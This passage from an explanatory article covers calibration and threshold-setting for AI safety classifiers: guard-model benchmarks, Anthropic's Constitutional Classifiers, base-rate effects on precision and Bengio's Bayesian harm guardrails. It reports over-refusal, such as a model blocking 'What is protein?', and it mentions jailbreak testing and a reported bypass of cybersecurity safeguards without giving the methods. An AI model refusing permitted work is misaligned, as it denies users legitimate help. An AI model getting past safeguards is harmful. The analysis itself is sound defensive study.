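| XSTest replies | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| PHTest | 15.1 | 7.5 | 23.8 | 23.5 |
| Average | 8.8 | 9.5 | 10.9 | 13.8 |

LLaDA-Guard leads Llama Guard 3 only slightly, and it had the lowest ECE of all 13 models on only one set, XSTest replies. It leads more clearly on average log loss, with 0.33 against 0.47 for Llama Guard 3.

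Its two largest errors were on the OpenAI set, where 31% of prompts are harmful, and on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". A prior of 50% is too high for both. Using 31% for the OpenAI set would multiply the odds by 0.45. The prior can't fully explain the errors, though, because only 13% of ToxicChat prompts are harmful, yet the ECE there was 4.0%.

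It is also unclear whether the low average is due to scoring text under each label. Lek and colleagues also had LLaDA-Guard predict the verdict word directly, using the same weights, and found that this gave worse rankings and lower F1 scores. They did not report the direct version's calibration, which would have been the most relevant comparison here.

Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models that predict the verdict directly, ranks prompts well but gives poorly calibrated scores. The largest version had the best average area under the precision-recall curve, 94.1% against 92.7% for LLaDA-Guard, but a lower F1 score at a threshold of 0.5, 82.8% against 84.9%. Both gaps were wider on ToxicChat, at 89.8% against 84.5% for ranking and 68.9% against 77.6% for F1. Lek and colleagues also found that Qwen3Guard made many more mistakes with confidence above 90%. Recalibration or a new threshold could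 recover much of the loss, which isn't possible with a saturated score.

Some of Qwen3Guard's apparent overconfidence may come from the way Lek and colleagues ran it. Pham and colleagues measured an ECE of 4.5% for the smallest version on the OpenAI set, while Lek and colleagues measured 28.8%. The F1 scores also differ, at 78.8% and 66.1%, so the two teams probably counted different verdicts as unsafe. Lek and colleagues used the model's "strict" mode.

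### Calibration during training

Pham and colleagues tried to teach calibration during training. They were concerned about guard models that learn from single prompts and replies but then have to judge other formats, such as the log of an AI agent that uses software tools. They had a language model rewrite 1,000 cases from public data sets as conversations, logs of one agent and logs of several agents working together. They then trained the smallest Qwen3Guard model further on the resulting 8,482 texts. The new model, UniGuard, takes its score from a small classifier attached to the language model's internal state.

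During training, the model sees two versions of the same case. Let *c* be its confidence in its verdict on one version, and *r* the probability that it gives to the correct label on the other. The calibration penalty is:

penalty = 0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

There is no penalty if *c* and *r* are within 0.05 of each other. If *c* is 0.95 and *r* is 0.60, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. If the values are swapped, it is 0.009. Pham and colleagues penalize overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence because an operator can send an uncertain case to a reviewer but will act on a confident mistake. The penalty is the same for a confident "safe" and a confident "unsafe", so it doesn't reflect how bad a miss is compared with a false block.

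Because the penalty is asymmetric, minimizing it doesn't produce exact calibration. Suppose that, for a group of similar texts, *r* is 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half. The average is 0.70, but a confidence of 0.65 gives the lowest expected penalty. The penalty mainly rewards consistency between formats, because *r* is one of the model's own probabilities and only the correct label connects the penalty to the truth.

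Pham and colleagues tested the result on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or rules. ATBench contains agent logs, PolicyGuardBench pairs agent logs with a written policy, and DynaBench supplies a policy with each conversation. The table gives the ECE in per cent:

| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, the starting point | 49.2 | 41.4 | 39.5 |
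| UniGuard without the penalty | 26.4 | 38.1 | 25.4 |
| UniGuard with temperature scaling | 22.4 | 20.7 | 12.3 |
| UniGuard with Thermometer | 9.1 | 12.6 | 9.0 |
| UniGuard with the penalty | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.9 |

The penalty improved calibration but barely changed the F1 scores, so the verdicts were about as good as before. Temperature scaling did less well, as it had in the test of nine guard models when the examples came from another source. Thermometer, which trains a second model to predict a suitable temperature, came fairly close to the penalty's results. Correcting scores after training can therefore work in unfamiliar settings if the correction adapts to the task.

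### Whether thresholds carry over

An operator might want UniGuard to decide the confident cases and send the rest to a person. Pham and colleagues chose a confidence threshold on their own development examples, requiring that the model decide at least 80% of them. They then applied the same threshold to the three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Decided, with penalty | Decided, without | F1 on decided cases, with penalty | F1, without |
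|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 73% | 34% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 78% | 42% | 67.2% | 79.9% |
| DynaBench | 76% | 41% | 82.3% | 85.4% |

With the penalty, an operator who had hired enough reviewers for 20% of cases would have sent them 22% to 27%. Without it, the reviewers would have received about three times as many cases as planned.

On PolicyGuardBench, UniGuard's F1 score was 64.8% on all cases and only 67.2% on those it decided, so setting aside the least confident fifth removed few of its mistakes. The version without the penalty had a higher F1 score on the cases it decided, but it decided far fewer of them. A fair comparison would have both versions decide the same share of cases, but Pham and colleagues don't report one.

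Their tests on unfamiliar settings are stronger evidence than tests on the training formats would be, but they still used benchmarks, and much of the training data was synthetic. They caution that the results may not extend to new tools or kinds of harm. Live agent logs could differ from these benchmarks at least as much as the benchmarks differ from each other.

### Sending uncertain videos to a slower model

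SafeLens also uses confidence to decide who or what judges a case. Its fast stage passes a video through a language model that can process images. A small classifier then uses the model's internal state to assign probabilities to seven categories: "safe" and six kinds of violation, such as violence or misinformation. If the highest probability is at least 0.9, its category is the final verdict.

Otherwise, the slow stage takes over. A captioning model describes each sampled frame. The language model receives the video, the captions and the fast stage's probabilities, then writes out its reasoning and gives a category. The fast stage takes 0.04 seconds and the slow stage about 5. On a test set of 535 AI-generated videos, the combination took 1.76 seconds on average and matched the slow stage's accuracy of 76.7%, averaged over the seven categories. Saturation in the slow stage doesn't affect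 the routing, because the routing uses the score from before any reasoning.

Nahin and colleagues chose the threshold from results on 644 real videos:

| Confidence threshold | Videos the fast stage decides | Accuracy on those videos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.9% | 85.7% |
| 0.7 | 86.0% | 88.8% |
| 0.8 | 79.5% | 91.2% |
| 0.9 | 67.4% | 94.9% |

The ECE of 5.4% comes from the same 644 videos. Nahin and colleagues had also used this set to decide which training videos to keep, by estimating which ones would improve predictions on it. The calibration figures are therefore probably too favourable. The researchers tested the whole system on another 1,004 real videos and found an average accuracy of 83.7%, but did not report its calibration there.

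The fast stage's average accuracy fell from 82.0% on the real videos to 73.1% on the AI-generated ones. Yet the running times imply that it still decided about two-thirds of them, a similar share to before. It seems to have remained about as confident while making more mistakes, although the extra mistakes could have been mainly among the videos it passed to the slower stage.

A more basic difference from a live platform is that three-quarters of the 644 videos break a rule. Suppose the fast stage is perfectly calibrated on these videos and gives one a probability of 0.9 for violence and 0.1 for "safe", just enough to decide the case without the slow stage. If only 1% of a platform's videos broke a rule and nothing else changed, the label-shift formula would reduce the probability of a violation to about 3%. SafeLens would still skip the slow stage and label the video as violent.

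## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and thresholds set by false alarms

An operator can treat a classifier's score as a ranking, rather than as a probability as SafeLens does, and choose the threshold by counting the classifier's mistakes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, does this with its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method needs no calibrated scores and works well for deciding whether to block a reply. It doesn't measure the probability that a flagged user is misusing the chatbot, which can be very low where misuse is rare.

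### Training from a written constitution

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that define permitted and restricted content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but restrict help with purifying certain chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies for each category. The researchers translate and reword these texts for variety, and add machine-written attacks and ordinary harmless texts. They then train one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the reply as the chatbot writes it.

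The reply classifier updates its score after every token. By the end of training, the score for a reply is the highest value reached so far. If the values run 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the score stays at 0.6, even though the later text made harm look less likely. This suits a filter that stops a reply immediately and can't reverse the decision, but it makes the score harder to read as a probability.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, whose scores are even further from probabilities. It includes a probe, a very small classifier that takes the chatbot's internal state as input. If two replies open with the same harmless passage and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, ordinary log loss would push the score for the shared passage to 0.5, the correct probability that the whole reply will have the harmful label. The researchers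 want a low score there because the passage itself is harmless, so they give tokens with high logits more weight in the loss. For example, if two tokens have logits of 3 and −2, the first gets 99.3% of the weight. This makes the score more useful for stopping a reply at the right moment, but less accurate as a probability.

### Choosing a threshold by counting false alarms

To flag about 0.1% of harmless conversations, an operator can score 10,000 of them, sort the scores, and put the threshold just below the tenth highest. This method works the same way whether that score is 0.97 or 0.03.

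Sharma and colleagues had two thresholds to set, one for requests and one for replies. They tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks (attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards) within three limits on false alarms:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more refusals than without classifiers on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations
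- at most 5% refusals on single requests from WildChat
- at most 5 points more refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse

Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler and stricter budget for most of their comparisons: 0.1% of WildChat.

A limit on false alarms makes the ranking near the top of the scale especially important, so saturated scores work badly with it. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares models at thresholds that flag at most 5% of safe items. A DeepSeek model nearly matched Iris Content Guard's F1 score on requests, at 88.5% against 88.8%, but under the 5% limit it caught only 46.6% of harmful requests, while Iris caught 78.6%.

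### Refusals, detection and cost

The first classifiers that Anthropic opened to outside testers refused about 44% of the company's ordinary traffic because the researchers had prioritized catching attacks. An improved version covering the same kinds of weapons refused about 1.74% and let through fewer attacks in a sample of those the testers had used. Better training therefore reduced false alarms without reducing detection, though the testers had not designed their attacks to beat the new version.

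Sharma and colleagues then built classifiers for chemical weapons alone. With these classifiers, Claude refused 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from training, compared with 14% without them. The 5,681 test attempts were all based on the same ten questions, so they provide less information than 5,681 independent attempts would. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 additional refusals. Running them increased the computation required by 23.7%.

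Much of the later work went into lowering that cost. In the successor system, the probe checks everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the request and reply together. The system then combines the two logits, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the larger classifier. The probe can afford many false alarms because its flags lead only to a second check. Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs:

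| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

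Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final design's extra computation at about 1% and emphasises the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. Much of that fall probably comes from a stricter threshold for refusing queries, because the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic once the researchers held it to the 0.1% limit. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged during a month's trial. The company describes these as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper doesn't report how many of the flags were mistakes.

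The vulnerability rates are based on very few discoveries. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final design and five in 569,000 on the previous design. If the final design had the same vulnerability rate as the previous one, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about half the time.

### Precision when misuse is rare

Recall and the false-positive rate each depend on the scores within a single class, which label shift leaves alone, so neither changes when misuse becomes rarer. Precision does change, because it compares flags from both classes. If *b* is the base rate:

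precision = recall × b / (recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

Take a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which are close to the detection rate and the tightest limit in the 2025 paper:

| Base rate of misuse | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 0.5% | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.5% | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.5% | 1.9% |

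In the last row, a million requests include 100 misuse attempts, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 0.5% of the other 999,900 requests, or about 5,000, so 95 of roughly 5,095 flags are correct, about one in 54. The base rate is invented because Anthropic has not published one in these papers. If the final design had the same recall and flagged 0.05% of this traffic, 95 of its 500 flags per million requests would be correct, or 19%.

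*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict unethical actions by AI, discusses this mistake as the base-rate fallacy. As with the odds correction for scores, a flag multiplies the odds of misuse by a fixed number, here 0.95/0.005, or 190. This raises the odds from 1:9,999 to only about 1:53.

The factor is also useful for comparing classifiers, because the classifier with the higher ratio of recall to false-positive rate has the higher precision at every base rate. *HALLMARK* (2026) makes this comparison for language models that look for invented citations. At a base rate of 2%, GPT-5.1's flags were correct 4.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash's were correct 9.3% of the time, although Gemini caught fewer of the invented citations.

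Real traffic can also change in ways that label shift doesn't allow for. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with an AUC of 0.879. When 2% of agents were under attack, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Precision rose to 11.7% when all the harmless activity was ordinary, and fell to 3.9% when all of it resembled attacks. The base rate was 2% each time, but the false-positive rate changed because the harmless cases were different.

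### Blocking a reply, banning an account, reporting a person

Blocking can be sensible even with a precision of 1.9%. In the example, the classifier stops 95 misuse attempts and wrongly refuses 5,000 requests, so it is worth using if a miss is more than about 53 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Few people would dispute that a miss is that much worse when the request is for help with a weapon that could kill thousands.

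The case is stronger if a false alarm barely inconveniences the user. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the user usually gets an answer from a less capable model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to fire on some requests it knows are likely harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

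This margin affects some harmless users more than others. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards fire in under 5% of sessions on average, yet the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a reporter triggered the switch to the weaker model by asking "What is protein?" *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused or rerouted some of their test prompts. A false-alarm limit averaged over all users can therefore look low even if a biology student triggers the filter constantly.

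In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model on biology queries. The company also vets some users separately. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it invites organizations in biomedical research and cybersecurity to apply for Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards. If vetting works, misuse is rarer among these users, so an even larger share of flags at the old threshold would be false.

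Banning an account needs much better evidence, because false alarms accumulate. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a harmless user who sends 1,000 requests can expect five flags and has a 99% chance of at least one. At 0.05%, the chance of at least one flag is still 39%. A rule that banned people after a single flag would mainly remove the heaviest users.

Requiring two flags would help if the classifier's mistakes were independent, but they rarely are. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is misusing the chatbot, and every user sends two requests. If mistakes were independent, two flags would multiply the odds by 190 twice, giving a 78% probability that the user is misusing it. But the classifier is likely to make the same mistake each time a toxicology student asks the same kind of question, so somebody has to read the conversations before banning the account.

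Reporting a person to the authorities is even more serious, and human review may not be enough to justify it. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones. Of the 5,095 flags in the example, they would pass on about 86 correct ones and 50 false ones, so more than a third of the reports would concern someone whose request was harmless.

Reviewers may also be unable to tell whether a user's work is legitimate. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The company could not determine whether the research was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). A correct flag establishes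 that a text falls into a restricted category, but reporting its author to the police implies something about what the author intends to do, which neither recall nor precision measures.

### A guarantee without calibrated scores

A threshold chosen on one sample may owe its low error rate to luck. To allow for this, an operator can test it on fresh labelled data and calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, does this for a classifier that sorts small pictures into ten classes. A rule accepts the classifier's answer if it seems reliable enough and otherwise abstains, so that a person or a slower model can decide. The aim is to accept as many answers as possible while keeping the error rate among them below 5%:

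1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the test labels.
2. For each threshold, count the accepted answers and the mistakes among them.
3. Calculate the Clopper–Pearson limit, which is the highest true error rate at which so few mistakes would still have a chosen small probability, such as 5%.
4. Make that probability smaller to allow for the number of candidates, because one of many thresholds could do well by luck.
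5. Among the thresholds whose limit is below the target, choose the one that accepts the most answers.

Gogulapati tested 315 combinations of reliability score, threshold and sample size, so divided the 5% by 315 (a Bonferroni correction). With 1,000 labelled pictures, one of the best rules accepted 846 answers, of which 15 (1.8%) were wrong, and the limit on the error rate was 4.03%. The limit would have been considerably lower, about 2.7%, for a single rule fixed in advance. On 10,000 new pictures, the rule accepted 8,482 answers, of which 2.05% were wrong.

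The classifier was overconfident, with an average confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 92.4% on one sample. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, which depends on counts of mistakes and not on the values of the scores. But a score that ranks pictures poorly can make the target impossible to meet. With only 250 labelled pictures, the two scores based on the distance between a picture and others of its class couldn't meet the 5% target at any threshold. Gogulapati used a single training run on one set of pictures, but the statistical method is standard and doesn't depend on the subject.

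For moderation, it is better to bound the false-positive rate than the error rate among accepted items. The latter changes with the base rate, as precision does, so a guarantee would lapse under label shift. Suppose an operator wants to flag at most 0.1% of harmless conversations and tests four thresholds on 20,000 of them. The limits below use a probability of 5%/4, or 1.25%:

| Threshold | False alarms | Observed rate | Clopper–Pearson limit |
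|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52 | 0.26% | 0.35% |
| 0.7 | 24 | 0.12% | 0.19% |
| 0.8 | 11 | 0.055% | 0.105% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.02% | 0.056% |

Only the 0.9 threshold meets the target. At 0.8, the observed rate is below the target but its limit is slightly above it, so the operator needs either to use 0.9 or to collect more data.

Showing that a false-positive rate is very low takes a lot of data. In the earlier example, half of all flags would be correct only if the false-positive rate fell to about 0.0095%. An operator would need about 31,500 harmless conversations without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a single threshold achieves this. When misuse is very rare, the operator can skip most of the labelling and count every flag in a random sample of traffic as a false alarm. This slightly overstates the false-positive rate, which is the safer error when the goal is to keep the rate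 below a limit.

### When future traffic differs from the test

The guarantee holds only if future items come from the same population as the test items. Even ordinary users can break this assumption. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of harmless WildChat requests. At the same thresholds, they flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic's classifiers, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat requests, refused a smaller share of the company's own traffic. Operators should therefore use a sample of their own traffic to set the threshold for a false-alarm budget.

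Recall is harder to guarantee, because people who misuse a chatbot have a reason to change what they write after a refusal, while most harmless users aren't trying to evade the classifier. A limit on false alarms may therefore remain roughly valid for months while the recall measured at launch becomes outdated within days.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within three days the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic judged the resulting behaviour low-risk because much weaker models could do the same, but it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is not an estimate of recall against other techniques people may try. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, so any earlier limit on false alarms no longer applied. By September,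 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, despite a wider safety margin for cybersecurity.

Operators can keep the false-alarm limit current by drawing a new random sample of traffic every week and counting the flags. They have no equally easy way to check recall, because a missed attempt raises no flag. If misuse makes up 1 in 10,000 requests, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 to find a single attempt, caught or missed. Anthropic instead pays outside testers to attack its classifiers, which at least measures recall against people who adapt.

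## Bayesian estimates of a defined harm event

Paying people to attack a classifier shows how often it misses restricted text, but not how often anyone comes to harm when it does. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose estimating the probability of harm directly. Their guardrail uses a defined harm event, weights competing theories of the world by the evidence for each, and blocks an action if the event is too likely to follow. Estimating the probability of such an event is much harder than predicting a label, and a neural network that estimates it can also be miscalibrated.

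### Averaging over theories

The harm event, H, either happens (H = 1) or doesn't (H = 0). A theory, written τ, gives a probability for everything the system might observe, and also for H. Each theory starts with a prior probability, P(τ). Once the system has data D, Bayes' rule gives the theory's posterior probability:

P(τ | D) = P(τ) × P(D | τ) / (sum of P(τ) × P(D | τ) over all theories)

P(D | τ) is the probability that the theory gave to the data that actually arrived, so theories that predicted the data well gain weight. Let *x* stand for a possible action and the situation in which the system would take it. The posterior predictive probability of harm is the average of the theories' harm probabilities, weighted by their posteriors:

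P(H = 1 | x, D) = sum over all τ of P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)

The simplest guardrail refuses the action if this average exceeds a threshold. Here is an invented case with three theories:

| Theory | Posterior | Harm probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The products add up to 0.051, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 allows the action. If theory B is true, however, the real probability of harm is 0.30.

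Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee whose members all fit the data equally well, although only one is right. Averaging their estimates is like taking a vote, in which the member who is right may be outnumbered. Acting on the most pessimistic estimate would always be safe, but a realistic set of theories includes far-fetched ones, some of which predict disaster from almost any action. The paper therefore looks for an upper bound based only on plausible theories.

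### Upper bounds from plausible theories

One bound is the harm probability under the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. In the table this is theory B, so the bound is 0.30 and the guardrail refuses the action. The bound is correct whenever the true theory has the highest posterior, because any theory with a larger product than the true one must then have a higher harm probability to make up for a posterior that is no higher.

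Bengio and colleagues proved that the true theory will eventually have the highest posterior and keep it, under these assumptions:

- the observations are independent draws from a single unchanging distribution
- the theories are distinct and form a countable set (one that could be written as a numbered list, even an endless one)
- the true theory is in the set and has a prior above zero

The proof doesn't give the number of observations this takes. If theory C is true, the system in the example doesn't have enough data yet, and its bound of 0.30 is far below the real value of 0.90.

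Independence is unrealistic for a system whose own actions affect what it observes next. A second bound does without it. Rank the theories from most to least probable, and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm probability among the theories kept:

| α | Theories kept | Upper bound on harm |
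|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | A, B | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | A, B, C | 0.90 |

Let δ be the chance of failure that the developer accepts. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound stays at or above the true probability of harm for as long as the system runs.

The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability. This inverse never rises on average as data arrive, and Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. If the true theory's prior is 0.25, the inverse starts at 4. A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, which is 80 in this case. So with at least 95% probability, the true theory's posterior always stays above 1/80, or 0.0125. If α is 0.01, the true theory then always stays among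 those kept, and the highest harm probability in the group is at least as high as the true one.

A weaker bound, which doesn't require the ranking, is the largest product divided by δ times the true theory's prior. Here it is 0.024/0.0125, or 1.92, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

In practice, nobody knows the true theory's prior. If a developer spreads the prior evenly over a million theories and accepts a 5% chance of failure, α has to be below 1 in 20 million. A guardrail that keeps theories this improbable will refuse nearly everything if even one of them predicts harm from most actions. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. Leaving the true theory out of the set is worse, because with independent data the posterior then concentrates on whichever theories come closest to predicting the observations, and those could still be badly wrong about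 harm.

The data may also not settle what H means. One theory might predict injuries and another *reports* of injuries. As long as every injury leads to a report, both fit the data equally well. The first time a report goes missing, the data favour the theory about reports, although the developer cares about injuries. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α will very probably keep both theories in the group until the first missing report. A system that counts tampering with the records as harm could therefore try to avoid even the first instance of tampering. This approach doesn't help with ordinary under-reporting, where the records are incomplete from the start.

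### The exploding bandit

To test the guardrails, Bengio and colleagues simulated a bandit, the slot-machine problem that also arises in Meta's review system. Each episode has ten arms and lasts up to 25 turns. Every arm has ten visible features, each randomly on or off. A random list, hidden from the agent, determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its active features on that list, and the actual reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent has one theory for each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists, and all the theories start with the same prior.

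The harm event is a reward above a fixed limit, which makes the bandit explode and ends the episode. The limit is roughly the best arm's average reward, and pulling an arm whose average reward equals the limit causes an explosion half the time. The setup imitates a business in which the most profitable actions are also the most dangerous. The agent tends to choose arms it expects to give high rewards, but on every turn a guardrail first removes any arm whose estimated harm probability exceeds a threshold. If the guardrail removes every arm, the episode ends.

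The researchers ran 10,000 episodes at several thresholds:

| Guardrail's estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|
| True probability, which a real system wouldn't have | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Average over theories | No explosions at low thresholds, frequent ones at higher thresholds |
| Theory with the largest product | Very cautious |
| Highest among plausible theories, α near 0 | Rejects almost every arm, so few explosions and little reward |
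| Highest among plausible theories, α near 1 | Rarely rejects an arm, so frequent explosions |

With intermediate values of α, the bound did about as well as the plain average, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more, so the test doesn't show a clear practical gain from using it.

Even knowing the exact harm probability didn't keep the agent safe at a threshold of 0.1, because the threshold applies to each action separately. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of an explosion. Limiting the risk for the whole episode to 10% would require a threshold of about 0.0042.

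In a separate run, the researchers measured how often the bound was at or above the true harm probability. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the proof gives no guarantee once α reaches about 0.001, but the bound held much more often than guaranteed. For large α, it usually underestimated the risk of arms with a 50% chance of exploding. The high success rate came from the safer arms, much as a majority of harmless content can make a moderation classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) look low.

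The conditions were also unusually favourable. A computer can list 1,024 theories and calculate their posteriors exactly, and the true theory was always among them. The simulation also drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. Stan's *Bayes is calibrated by construction* explains that Bayesian estimates are calibrated when the truth is drawn from the prior and the data come from the model. In the real world, a developer has to guess the prior, and the truth isn't drawn from it, so calibration is not guaranteed.

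### Scientist AI

A guardrail for real chatbots would need far more theories than any computer could list. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) outlines a system called Scientist AI to deal with this. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain its data, and a neural network trained to approximate the average of the theories' predictions. The researchers intend it to have no goals. It could check the actions of other AI systems, or its own answers, and withhold an answer if the estimated probability of harm were too high. One of the paper's examples is a user who wants help designing a bioweapon.

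Their description of the guardrail doesn't always refer to a harm event. In one version, the system considers several interpretations of a safety rule and estimates the probability that an output violates at least one plausible interpretation. Suppose two interpretations are equally plausible and an answer clearly violates only one. Averaging over the interpretations gives 0.5, while the "at least one" version gives nearly 1. The stricter version is sensible when a rule is ambiguous, but it estimates the probability that an output violates a written rule, which is a content label and not a harm event.

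In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare a neural network's search for good theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. The network could miss a mountain altogether, or find one without locating its peak. For the second error, they suggest putting a confidence interval around the estimated harm probability and using a more conservative threshold. If the threshold is 0.05 and the estimate is 0.03, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.08, a guardrail that compares the upper bound with the threshold would refuse. The interval offers little protection if the network has never found the theory that predicts the harm.

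Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. The following year, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a formal safety argument for it. Their guardrail measures how much releasing an answer would change the probability of the harm event:

change = logit Q(H | c, answer released) − logit Q(H | c, answer withheld)

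Q is the neural network's estimate, *c* is the context (such as the conversation so far), and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The guardrail counts a negative change as zero and withholds the answer if the change reaches a threshold. The formula compares two versions of the same situation that differ only in whether the system releases the answer. Comparing past conversations in which the system answered with those in which it refused could be misleading, because the refused users probably had different aims.

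A change of 0.69 in log-odds means that the odds double, as when the probability rises from one in a million to two in a million, or from 1% to about 2%. Releasing the answer adds roughly 10,000 times as much probability in the second case, but the guardrail's measure is the same for both. The rule based on expected damage would instead multiply the added probability by the damage from the event and compare the result with the value of the answer. Small changes can also add up over many answers, even if each answer stays below its own threshold, so Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the whole deployment.

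The 2026 design also separates facts from statements about them. Its training data would record most texts as something a certain person said at a certain time, and the system would have to infer whether it was true. A rater's verdict of "unsafe" would therefore be a record of what the rater said, and the system would have to infer from other evidence whether the text was likely to hurt anyone.

The paper's main theorem addresses the risk that training produces a predictor whose errors combine to allow harm. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users before severe harm occurred. If 1% of possible predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the researchers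 give the figure only to convey scale. A real predictor would tend to repeat a mistake in similar conversations, so the true share could be vastly larger.

The theorem excludes deliberate misuse by people and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It therefore doesn't cover a user who asks for help with a bioweapon, one of the cases for which the 2025 paper proposed a guardrail. It also measures safety against the ideal posterior given the training data, and that posterior can be wrong about the world.

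There is no published evidence yet of how well such a guardrail works on real requests. The 2026 paper leaves empirical validation to future work. LawZero's research page describes overviews of Scientist AI and a study of whether language models can detect disturbances to their internal states, but no guardrail test. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail.

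### One request, scored both ways

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which cleaning products they must never mix, and what happens if they do. A guard model gives the request a score of 0.85 for "dangerous chemistry". If the score is calibrated, reviewers would apply that label to 85% of requests with that score.

To estimate a harm probability, somebody first has to name an event and a period. One possibility is that, within 30 days, someone in the user's home needs hospital treatment after breathing fumes from cleaning products. The theories then concern why the user is asking. All the numbers here are invented:

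| Reason for asking | Share of users | Event if answered, per million | Event if refused, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid an accident | 20% | 10 | 50 |
| Curiosity | 79.99% | 1 | 1 |
| To hurt someone | 0.01% | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| All users | 100% | 4.8 | 11.8 |

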